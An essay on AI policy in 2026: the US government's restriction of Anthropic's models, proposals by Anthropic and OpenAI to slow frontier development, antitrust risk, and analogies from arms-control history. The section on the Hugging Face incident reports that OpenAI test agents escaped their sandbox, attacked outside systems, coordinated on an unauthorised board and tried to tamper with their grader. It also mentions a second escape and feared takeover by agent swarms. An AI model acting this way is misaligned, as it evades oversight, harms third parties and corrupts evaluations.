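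Meta put $65 million into its political campaign on AI for the 2026 midterm elections and then withdrew $25 million of it, according to the journalist Teddy Schleifer, whom thezvi quotes. thezvi describes this as money against regulation. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and paid at least $90,000 over a year to promote data centre construction in California. This spending shows that both companies care about the outcome, but not whether they want to burden competitors, defend themselves or promote what they see as good policy.

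### When the government uses safety powers

Governments can put some companies at a disadvantage by enforcing safety rules only against them. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter ordering it to get government approval before making either model available to users abroad or to any foreign national. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic cut off all customers that evening to ensure it complied, and the shutdown lasted nineteen days.

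The Decoder reports that Amazon and five other companies had raised concerns about Fable 5. Amazon had found what it considered a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. The government spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and Anthropic refused. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the method was little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it exposed only minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate.

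Amazon competes with Anthropic in AI but is also a major investor in it. According to aicentral, that stake added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon had a lot to lose from damaging Anthropic, so its warning is unlikely to have been simply an attempt to hurt a rival.

Officials gave two reasons for acting against Anthropic alone. One official told Axios that no other model on the market exceeded the capability Mythos had reached. The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown* reports the other reason, that the order was specific to how Anthropic had responded to the government's concerns. The first reason would apply to any company with an equally capable model. The second makes the restriction depend on how a company behaves towards officials. That is legitimate if the company refuses to fix a real flaw,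 but a government could also use this reason to punish a company it disliked. Fortune (2026) reported that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, also lost time. At the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June, and it had to wait until 8 July for approval of a broad launch. That counts against the idea that officials wanted to help OpenAI, although OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and had good reason to cooperate. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He worries more that the precedent lets a president hold back one company's model while approving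 that of a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested.

Outsiders could not easily detect such favouritism. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration has kept its testing framework secret, so it is unclear which models the framework covers or who may see it. De Mooy (2026) accepts the case for security reviews in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, but argues that the government could publish the thresholds that trigger them while keeping its test methods classified, as it has done for encryption. A company could then challenge an order by showing that a rival's model had crossed the same threshold.

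The June order may help explain why Anthropic later proposed such narrow blocking powers. The journalist Kelsey Piper concluded from the October draft that the company was terrified of letting the executive branch stop it at will. But the draft would have only partly protected Anthropic. It barred departments other than Commerce from suspending a model, and Commerce had issued the June order. Cimino also wrote that the bill would leave the government's export controls in place.

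## Who would gain from the slowdown proposed in 2026?

A law that requires audits or licences slows developers indirectly, by raising their costs. In 2026 some of the leading developers proposed slowing development directly, at every frontier company including their own. They said this was for safety. Critics pointed out that the companies proposing the slowdown were already ahead.

### The Hugging Face incident and the staff petition

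In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, on exploiting software flaws. About 1,200 of them escaped their sealed test environment, and hundreds attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the legal issues by the law firm Holland & Knight. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to tamper with the system grading them. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning (the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and work on its next-generation Astra model.

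Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that it asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

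The signatories were asking for the ability to slow down later, so the petition did not commit any company to a delay. They wanted the government involved because of what the petition called "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

### Amodei's plan and the White House Accord

In an essay of 12 September, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

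The plan had three steps. First, developers would give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing, employee-like access to check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone and asked governments to require it of other frontier developers. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

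Amodei ruled out a halt to training. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. The evaluators could report a company that broke its commitments, but that would not be enough to enforce a limit on everyone. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei considered regulation the most effective method because it would also cover companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

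Like Altman and Musk, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expressed support the same day. But *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the three endorsed "variations" on the plan, so their support was not a promise to carry out all three steps.

The White House Accord of 29 September was much weaker. It called for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls worked, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee to ensure that problems were fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the controls should also stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, an obvious response to the summer's incidents. The Accord set no limit on the pace of development. NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* reports that it included no penalties and did not specify who would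 choose the auditors or what standards they would apply.

Signing the text therefore required little, and people with opposite aims could claim it as progress. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was "a start", while Sacks treated it as a finished job and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allowed for both views because it said that turning the steps into law might make sense.

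### The proposals of November

On 22 November Pachocki proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to define limits on AI. Eight days later OpenAI made a proposal based on this measure. OpenAI called for "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for developers to have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test at the first threshold would be how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI had already published its own perplexity figures, which it considers commercially sensitive.

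OpenAI did not say where the first threshold should be, who would judge a developer's safeguards or what would happen to a company that ignored the limits. On these points, it said only that society must decide how far AI should go. It also said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. Without a threshold or a judge, it is hard to imagine an event that would show OpenAI had broken that commitment.

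Amodei's second essay, published the same day, was more specific. Two of its five elements would directly slow development. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially. The other would block the training or release of models that reached certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. The government would have the power to enforce both.

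Amodei also said that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). This was a marked change from the draft bill Anthropic had circulated in October.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam complained that Amodei spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. This is not quite fair, because Amodei wanted a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". A more serious gap is that Amodei's essay rarely mentions an international agreement, as the forecaster Eli Lifland notes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States could not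 slow down for that long without such an agreement because its lead over China is much shorter.

### What the companies gave up

OpenAI says that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". It describes this as time for safety and security work, but Fortune reported on 26 September that the company was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. Stopping after two escapes is better than carrying on, and it may well have been expensive, but it is limited evidence of whether OpenAI would stop before anything had gone wrong. OpenAI did not specify the length of the pause in its statement.

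Anthropic had no such incident, but it delayed the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches human intentions. Anthropic has moved dozens of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and is moving over 100 more, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

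Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be half its lead. But Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay. Lifland's group modelled a six-week delay in pretraining and found that it pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

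Anthropic also adopted a waiting period of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Research on safety is exempt. Lifland found that this rule would matter more than the training delay if Anthropic kept it up, though much less than the wait Amodei wants in law:

| Waiting period | Status | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
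|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic is trying it as an experiment | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | Amodei wants Congress to require it | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are medians from very wide ranges. The figures for the longer wait are also based on the generous assumption that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model.

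Anthropic could have lost a lot even if the effect on dangerous capabilities was small. It can lose sales when a model is late or when it pauses general releases of new frontier models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wrote that keeping Mythos back from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But it adds that Anthropic kept releasing products during the autumn, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and Fable 5.2 three weeks before the second.

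Anthropic can easily reverse all of these steps. It decides when its security is good enough to begin training and which research counts as safety work, and it can end the 14-day experiment whenever it likes. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date, so outsiders can't verify the length of the delay. A waiting period set by Congress would be much harder to escape, so in this respect Anthropic is asking for a stronger constraint than it has accepted voluntarily.

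The timing of Anthropic's share sale made people suspicious, because the company listed its shares on 19 November and announced the delay 11 days later. However, its prospectus of 26 October had disclosed a decision to postpone pretraining "for more than a month" in the section on risks to investors. A company using the delay to promote its shares would be unlikely to have mentioned it there first and saved the publicity until after the sale. The disclosure is also decent evidence that the delay was real, because a prospectus carries legal weight. The suspicion is harder to dismiss for the first essay, because it came before the sale and drew enormous attention.

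Anthropic's shares rose about 8% early on the day of the second essay and closed 15.9% higher, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On the same day, the index company MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes, which forced some funds to buy the shares regardless of the essay. OpenAI, by contrast, postponed its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", in Altman's words, although Basu reports that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

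### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Suppose four companies sell AI subscriptions at the same price, and each spends heavily on improving its models because it would otherwise lose customers to the other three. If all four agree to slow down together, they keep their customers and save money, while subscribers pay the same for products that improve more slowly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act exists to prevent this harm, whether the companies agree to raise prices, make fewer goods or improve them less. Holland & Knight warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as competitors restricting output or slowing innovation.

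Companies cannot rely on good intentions alone to defend a pacing agreement under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap work would endanger the public, but the Court held that competitors cannot defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. A pacing agreement might fare better if a court saw it as a safety standard that affected the speed of development only as a side effect. Existing law protects companies that do research together or set standards, but Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial.

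Amodei saw the problem and asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The government would not have to take part in the conversations. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, the companies might still face legal trouble in Europe even with a US waiver, because no authority there could grant one.

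Altman replied two days later that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Altman was talking about giving people confidence in safety, while Amodei wanted the companies to discuss limits on how fast they improve their products. Developers can probably discuss how to test a model or protect it from theft without much legal risk, but an agreement to limit the pace of improvement is much riskier.

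Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether the requested antitrust waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, objected to the request, and the smaller developer Cohere criticized it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a "ruse" and argue that companies can hold safety talks without an exemption. But an article in Lawfare argued in March that real and perceived legal uncertainty does discourage developers from cooperating on safety. Both could be true, since a company can fear lawsuits and also use that fear to justify a waiver it wants for other reasons.

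Four subscribers filed a class action, Buist v. Anthropic, on 18 September, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and describes the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint treats Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as proof of intent.

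The plaintiffs accept that AI may need to slow down, and their complaint does not say that the safety concerns are fake. They want public rules instead of a private deal. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House to regulate AI.

Statements of support are weak evidence of an agreement, because a company can publicly back a rival's idea without promising the rival anything. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, gave the plaintiffs stronger evidence when he confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. But those discussions may have been about safety practices rather than slowing down. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers received worse products, which will be difficult because the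 companies released so many new models in the autumn. Those releases make it harder, though, for the companies to persuade critics that they have slowed down.

The Accord has only complicated the antitrust question. Its signatories agreed, with the president's approval, to meet regularly to set standards. But a voluntary accord does not change the Sherman Act, and private plaintiffs can sue even if the government chooses not to.

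### Companies that do not join

Anthropic and OpenAI want every frontier developer to accept the same limits. OpenAI called putting human control ahead of building superintelligence a commitment that "every frontier lab should be willing to make", which invites people to ask why other companies have not made it. Such pressure can work quickly. In September, Altman matched Amodei's promise within hours.

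A company can also be left isolated for reasons other than carelessness. A smaller developer may lack the staff to host evaluators, or may think that companies with more dangerous models should go first. Cohere's safety framework scored lowest of the 12 in Stelling and colleagues' study, so the company might have further to go than its rivals to meet a common standard. The Accord's signatories could also set standards that later become law, and companies that had no say in them might then have to follow rules written by their competitors. China Daily made a similar complaint on China's behalf, calling the plan a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced".

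None of this shows that Anthropic or OpenAI used a wedge strategy. A company trying to isolate its rivals would want terms those rivals could not accept, but the large developers accepted outside evaluation with little difficulty. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a clear reason to want everyone to join, since a developer outside the agreement could overtake those inside it. The suspicion of a wedge strategy would be stronger if the two companies had the power to exempt smaller companies or give them a say in the standards, and refused.

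Google has joined most of the public statements. Hassabis backed Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety signed the petition, and Google chief executive Sundar Pichai signed the Accord. Google has also kept developing AI rapidly, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In September, Google executive Logan Kilpatrick said the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Freedom Bunker quotes one reaction contrasting Google, which was possibly achieving self-improvement, with Amodei, who was asking the government to stop it.

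That contrast is a little unfair to Google, which had not promised to release fewer models, and Anthropic and OpenAI also launched new products that autumn. It would be stronger evidence if Google refused to delay a training run or adopt a waiting period after its rivals had done so. Google is not known to have matched either of Anthropic's steps, but by early December it had had only a few days to respond.

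### Alarm, advantage or relief

Whether the leading company gains from a slowdown depends on the form it takes. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another and both halve their speed. The follower now needs six months to reach the leader's present level, so the lead has doubled. A fixed ceiling shortens the lead, because the follower can keep advancing while the leader waits. Both OpenAI and Amodei want thresholds that a developer may pass once it has adequate safeguards. The leader would have to stop at such a threshold first, but if it is also ahead in safety, it can continue while its rivals wait.

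One reason to suspect that Anthropic wants to protect its lead is that it was winning the race it proposed to slow, as Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. It was beating OpenAI, had reported two profitable quarters in a row, and was preparing to sell shares. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI so dominated the frontier that others would struggle to catch up. Both companies published proposals in November.

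Amodei has answered this charge. In August he wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", as Fortune (2026) reported. The waiting period supports him to some extent. If it applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own version does, it would mostly hold back whoever was ahead. Staff at Google and Meta also signed the petition, and Musk backed the September essay, although the leaders' advantage would be their loss. (Musk might have hoped to catch up while the leaders waited.)

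There is also good evidence that the alarm is real. The Hugging Face incident frightened people at several companies. The evaluator METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. That supports the first of Amodei's two reasons. OpenAI's record is more mixed. On the day of the Accord, The New York Times reported that its executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The events of July may have shocked them into taking the danger seriously, but Amodei has a much longer record of concern.

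Anthropic waits 14 days, although it thinks the law should require 60 to 90. Alarm alone does not explain this, but a developer racing its rivals has a reason to behave this way. Anthropic's rivals are only a few months behind, so it could lose most of its lead by waiting 90 days alone, but it would lose little if everyone waited. OpenAI says that shared standards are needed to keep careful developers from being at a disadvantage, and the petition gave the same reason for wanting government help. Anthropic had earlier said that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". In June, Tech Trenches dismissed this as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that one rival would always refuse.

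That objection applies to a conditional promise that relies on goodwill. It is weaker against a law, which would also bind the reluctant rival. The best test of whether these companies want relief from the race is therefore how hard they work to get such a law passed. Anthropic's draft bill in October was a poor start. The November essay is a better one, but an essay is only limited evidence of that effort.

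The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the motives for the slowdown matter less than the length of the delay. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that the slowdown would gain 84 days if there are six more generations of Claude before AI escapes human control and each 14-day wait delays the process by its full length. He believes a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei rejects this because he thinks that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

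Häggström's estimate is generous to Anthropic, since researchers can keep working with older models during each wait. Lifland, whose model accounts for this, estimates the gain at two to four weeks. Even the legal wait would delay the two milestones by only about two to five months, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. An agency might close some of the gap by lengthening the wait or blocking an unsafe model. Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about negotiating.

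## How have states used arms talks to delay or divide rivals?

A government invited to join another in slowing AI development has to work out what the other side wants from the talks. Governments have faced this problem in arms talks for more than a century. In some of the older cases, historians can now read what officials told each other in private, which nobody can yet do for AI.

### Why states limit weapons

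*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three purposes, each based on a different theory of why wars happen. People who blame arms manufacturers and military culture want disarmament, because it would weaken the groups that promote war. People who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability, which they seek by limiting those weapons while allowing defensive ones. People who blame aggressive states want advantage, which they seek through agreements that restrict those states more than their own country.

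Seeking advantage isn't necessarily cynical, because if one state is more likely to start a war, keeping it weaker makes war less likely. Rivals rarely agree on which of them is the dangerous one, but they can still reach an agreement if it gives each a different advantage. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States secured a ten-to-six lead over Japan in battleship tonnage but agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan stronger close to home.

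Maurer's main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles. Supporters of stability, including the State Department and the US arms control agency, wanted these limits because a country that could shoot down incoming missiles might be tempted to attack first. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, disagreed. They thought American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better missile defence than anything the Soviets could build, and they wanted to begin with 12 sites.

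In August 1969 the first phase of the system survived in the Senate only through the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Laird and Packard concluded that they would not get their 12 sites soon, so they changed tactics and began to promote a strict limit that would hold the Soviets to whatever Congress was willing to fund. The United States proposed one or two sites each in April 1970, and the Soviets accepted the idea at once. That summer Congress began to look more generous, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer. In 1971 the Defense Department insisted on four American sites for every Soviet one. President Richard Nixon eventually settled for equal numbers because he thought the Soviets would accept nothing else.

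The treaty still gave Laird and Packard some of what they wanted. It allowed research and limited testing, and either side could withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. In the 1980s supporters of disarmament also backed the treaty, arguing that two countries without missile defences could safely make deep cuts in their arsenals. The United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001, after its technology had improved and Russia had refused to change the terms. Maurer sees the withdrawal as the natural culmination of one of the treaty's founding purposes.

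The internal papers establish what Laird and Packard wanted in 1971. They are much weaker evidence that the withdrawal was the success of their plan, because a different administration made that decision 30 years later, partly out of concern about missiles from smaller states. The Soviet Union also pursued advantage, and broke the treaty by building a prohibited radar at Krasnoyarsk (Egel and Vaynman 2021, *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*). Laird and Packard's support for the treaty was strategic but sincere, since they did want an agreement.

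### Delay: Russia and the Hague conference

In August 1898 the Russian foreign minister told the ambassadors in St Petersburg that Tsar Nicholas II wanted an international conference to halt the arms race. The public expected disarmament. According to Hawkins (1986), in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899*, Russia wanted only to stop armaments growing, without reducing them or upsetting the balance of power. A freeze like this most helps a country that expects to fall behind.

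There is direct evidence that Russia expected arms talks to delay a rival. *Great Britain and the First Hague Conference* (Kaplan, 1973) traces the idea for the conference to a memorandum that the war minister, General Kuropatkin, sent the Tsar in March 1898. Austria-Hungary was preparing to buy rapid-fire field guns modelled on a new French design. Russia would have to match them, and neither empire had money to spare. Kuropatkin suggested asking Austria-Hungary to join Russia in halting spending on new military equipment.

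Russia's finance minister, Sergei Witte, thought the offer to Austria was dangerous. He believed Austria would see through it and take it as a sign of weakness, and that foreign lenders might conclude Russia was close to bankruptcy. He suggested inviting all the powers to a conference instead. This would make the same request look less desperate, though Witte is not known to have put it that way.

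Historians disagree about what Witte wanted. Greising and Imholte (2023) write in *First Hague Peace Conference* that he thought a ten-year moratorium could bring the leading military states down to Russia's level. Kaplan finds Witte's reasons obscure. A friend of Witte's claimed that the aim was to reassure foreign lenders, but French investors were already buying Russian bonds eagerly. In April 1899 Witte told the German ambassador that he expected no important agreement and supported the proposal mainly to discredit officials in his own government who favoured adventures in China and the Near East, though he may have been telling the ambassador what suited him.

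The Tsar seems to have been sincere. Kaplan judges that his interest in peace and arms limits was genuine, although the conference was not his idea. Ivan Bloch, a railway magnate who argued that the next war would be so long and expensive that nobody could win it, may also have influenced him. *British Peace Activism and 'New' Diplomacy* (Hucker, 2015) describes Bloch's book as the inspiration for the Tsar's invitation. The historian Carlton Hayes, whom Econlib quotes, was less generous, writing that neither the Tsar nor his foreign minister quite deserved their reputation for idealism because Witte had pushed them into it. Best, in *Peace conferences and the century of total war*, surmises that the Tsar's motives were mixed, which fits the documents and is probably right. If he wanted peace, he would likely have welcomed a peace proposal from ministers who wanted to save money.

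Other governments suspected a trick from the start. Kaiser Wilhelm II thought Russia was running out of money, and said he would attend the "conference comedy" but keep his dagger at his side. Hucker reports that Britain's War Office told its delegates to make sure the talks were not a ruse to shrink the navy so that other powers could combine against it.

If Russia hoped to delay its rivals, it failed. German delegates replied that their country could afford both weapons and social spending, and the 26 states at The Hague agreed only that limits on military budgets were "extremely desirable". But the delegates also agreed on measures that Kuropatkin had not asked for: rules for war on land, a ban on projectiles that spread poison gas, and a permanent court of arbitration for disputes between states. They also set up a procedure for joint inquiries, which Britain and Russia used a few years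 later, after the Russian fleet fired on British fishing boats that it had mistaken for Japanese torpedo boats. Best credits the procedure with helping them avoid a serious international dispute.

A state that was behind in AI would have a similar reason to propose a freeze. Its rivals would be right to notice this, but the freeze could also benefit them, just as Kuropatkin's plan would have saved Austria money.

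### Preparing to test during a test ban

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting nuclear tests and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. It had just finished an intense series of its own, and the Americans were about to begin one. President Dwight Eisenhower complained about the timing. But *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) reports that he then ordered more tests for the American series because he expected that he might announce a pause afterwards. The Soviets also responded to the prospect of a pause by resuming tests. They carried out 17 in September and October, and two more in the first days of November, when the pause had supposedly begun.

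The pause was meant to give them time to negotiate a permanent ban. In January 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser reported new data showing that the smallest underground explosion outsiders could detect was about 20 kilotons, more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, and not about 5 kilotons as previously estimated. The Americans therefore wanted many more monitoring stations, but the Soviets resisted intrusive inspection.

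Some American officials then stopped expecting a treaty. At a White House meeting in February 1959, Douglas Dillon of the State Department said that the United States had originally wanted an agreement, but that propaganda had "now moved into the ascendency". Future tactics would aim to keep the Russians from blaming Washington when the talks failed. This is unusually direct evidence that a government kept negotiating for purposes other than agreement, though it doesn't show that everyone in the administration had given up. Two months later the United States offered a narrower ban on atmospheric tests, which was much easier to verify, and McDonnell thinks some hope of a treaty may have survived.

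The promises not to test nuclear weapons were also weakening. From the end of 1959, the United States said it was free to test but would continue to abstain. The Soviet Union had promised to abstain only as long as the Western powers did, and France, an American ally, began testing in February 1960.

At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. Time reported that the first explosion followed 49 hours later, so the preparations must have begun well before the announcement. How long the Soviets had been planning this, and why, is still disputed.

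*Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (Office of the Historian, 1961), a secret US intelligence estimate dated 7 September, concluded that Moscow had probably decided in late July to resume testing, but had been preparing its test sites for many months in case they were needed. The analysts thought Soviet leaders had expected the Americans to resume first and take the blame. When that didn't happen, the Soviets had to decide whether to go first. Their generals wanted new tests, and the West's firmness in the Berlin crisis had made a show of strength more attractive.

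The decision may have come slightly earlier. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, recalled in his *Memoirs* (1990) that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told a meeting of scientists on 10 July that tests would resume in the autumn. Sakharov objected, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others.

The decision has at least two other explanations. Bowdoin College's *Beneath the Surface* (2023) attributes it to the deadlock over inspection. According to Realtime1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Khrushchev said that he had acted "with an aching heart" because the West was threatening war over Germany. All of these pressures could have contributed. The evidence suggests that Moscow kept itself ready to leave the moratorium and concealed how ready it was, but none of it suggests that Moscow entered the moratorium in 1958 intending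 to break it.

More than three weeks before the Soviet announcement, the Americans were also making preparations, on a smaller scale. On 7 August 1961 President John F. Kennedy approved laboratory experiments with a force of up to one ton, and the next day the White House asked for a standby plan for resuming tests, according to the Office of the Historian's *August 1961*. The United States tested a device underground on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. McDonnell concludes that by the spring of 1961 both sides were trying to get out of the moratorium and leave the other with the blame. But the Soviet Union broke it, with a large series of explosions in the atmosphere.

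Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported that by early 1962 Kennedy was demanding that any new agreement include inspection for nuclear test preparations as well as for tests. A state could likewise use a pause in AI training to prepare, by improving its methods and collecting chips and data.

### A secret breach: Soviet biological weapons

The Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 for nearly two decades. The convention was a treaty, unlike the moratorium, which was an informal arrangement that both sides could openly abandon. The treaty bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it did not provide for inspectors. A government that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

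The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons work after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's second-in-command, moved to the United States and later described its work on anthrax, plague and smallpox in *Biohazard* (1999).

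Outsiders had an early clue in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Matthew Meselson and colleagues mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. By then the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had admitted that the military was responsible.

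The Soviet breach is therefore well documented, but the reasons for it are less clear. Moscow did not need the convention to make the United States give up biological weapons, because Nixon had already renounced them in 1969 without asking for anything in return. The convention did help to make the American decision permanent, and it gave the continuing Soviet programme some cover.

Fear may also have contributed to the Soviet breach. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former US diplomat, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret US programme. If Garthoff is right, an American attempt to gain an advantage helped undermine a treaty that the United States was keeping, though the Soviet Union would still be responsible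 for breaking it.

### Division: the test ban and China

*The Power to Divide* (Crawford 2022) argues that a wedge strategy, an attempt to split rivals, works best when a state makes credible concessions to its enemy's current or likely allies. Threats may push the rivals closer together.

An earlier article, *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* (Crawford 2011), gives two examples from before the Second World War. Britain tried to accommodate Italy to keep it away from Germany, but failed. Germany accommodated the Soviet Union in 1939, which kept Moscow out of a coalition against it for almost two years. The political scientist Yasuhiro Izumikawa objects that states often use coercion to divide their enemies. He agrees that they usually prefer rewards, but thinks they turn to coercion when they feel gravely threatened.

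The Partial Test Ban Treaty looks like an attempt to divide rivals by offering rewards. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it on 5 August 1963, according to the National Security Archive. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. The three signatories had years of test data and could keep testing underground, while China was still working towards its first bomb and planned to test it in the open air. Any state could join on the same terms, but they would have restricted China far more. Beijing called the treaty a fraud and refused to sign, as did France.

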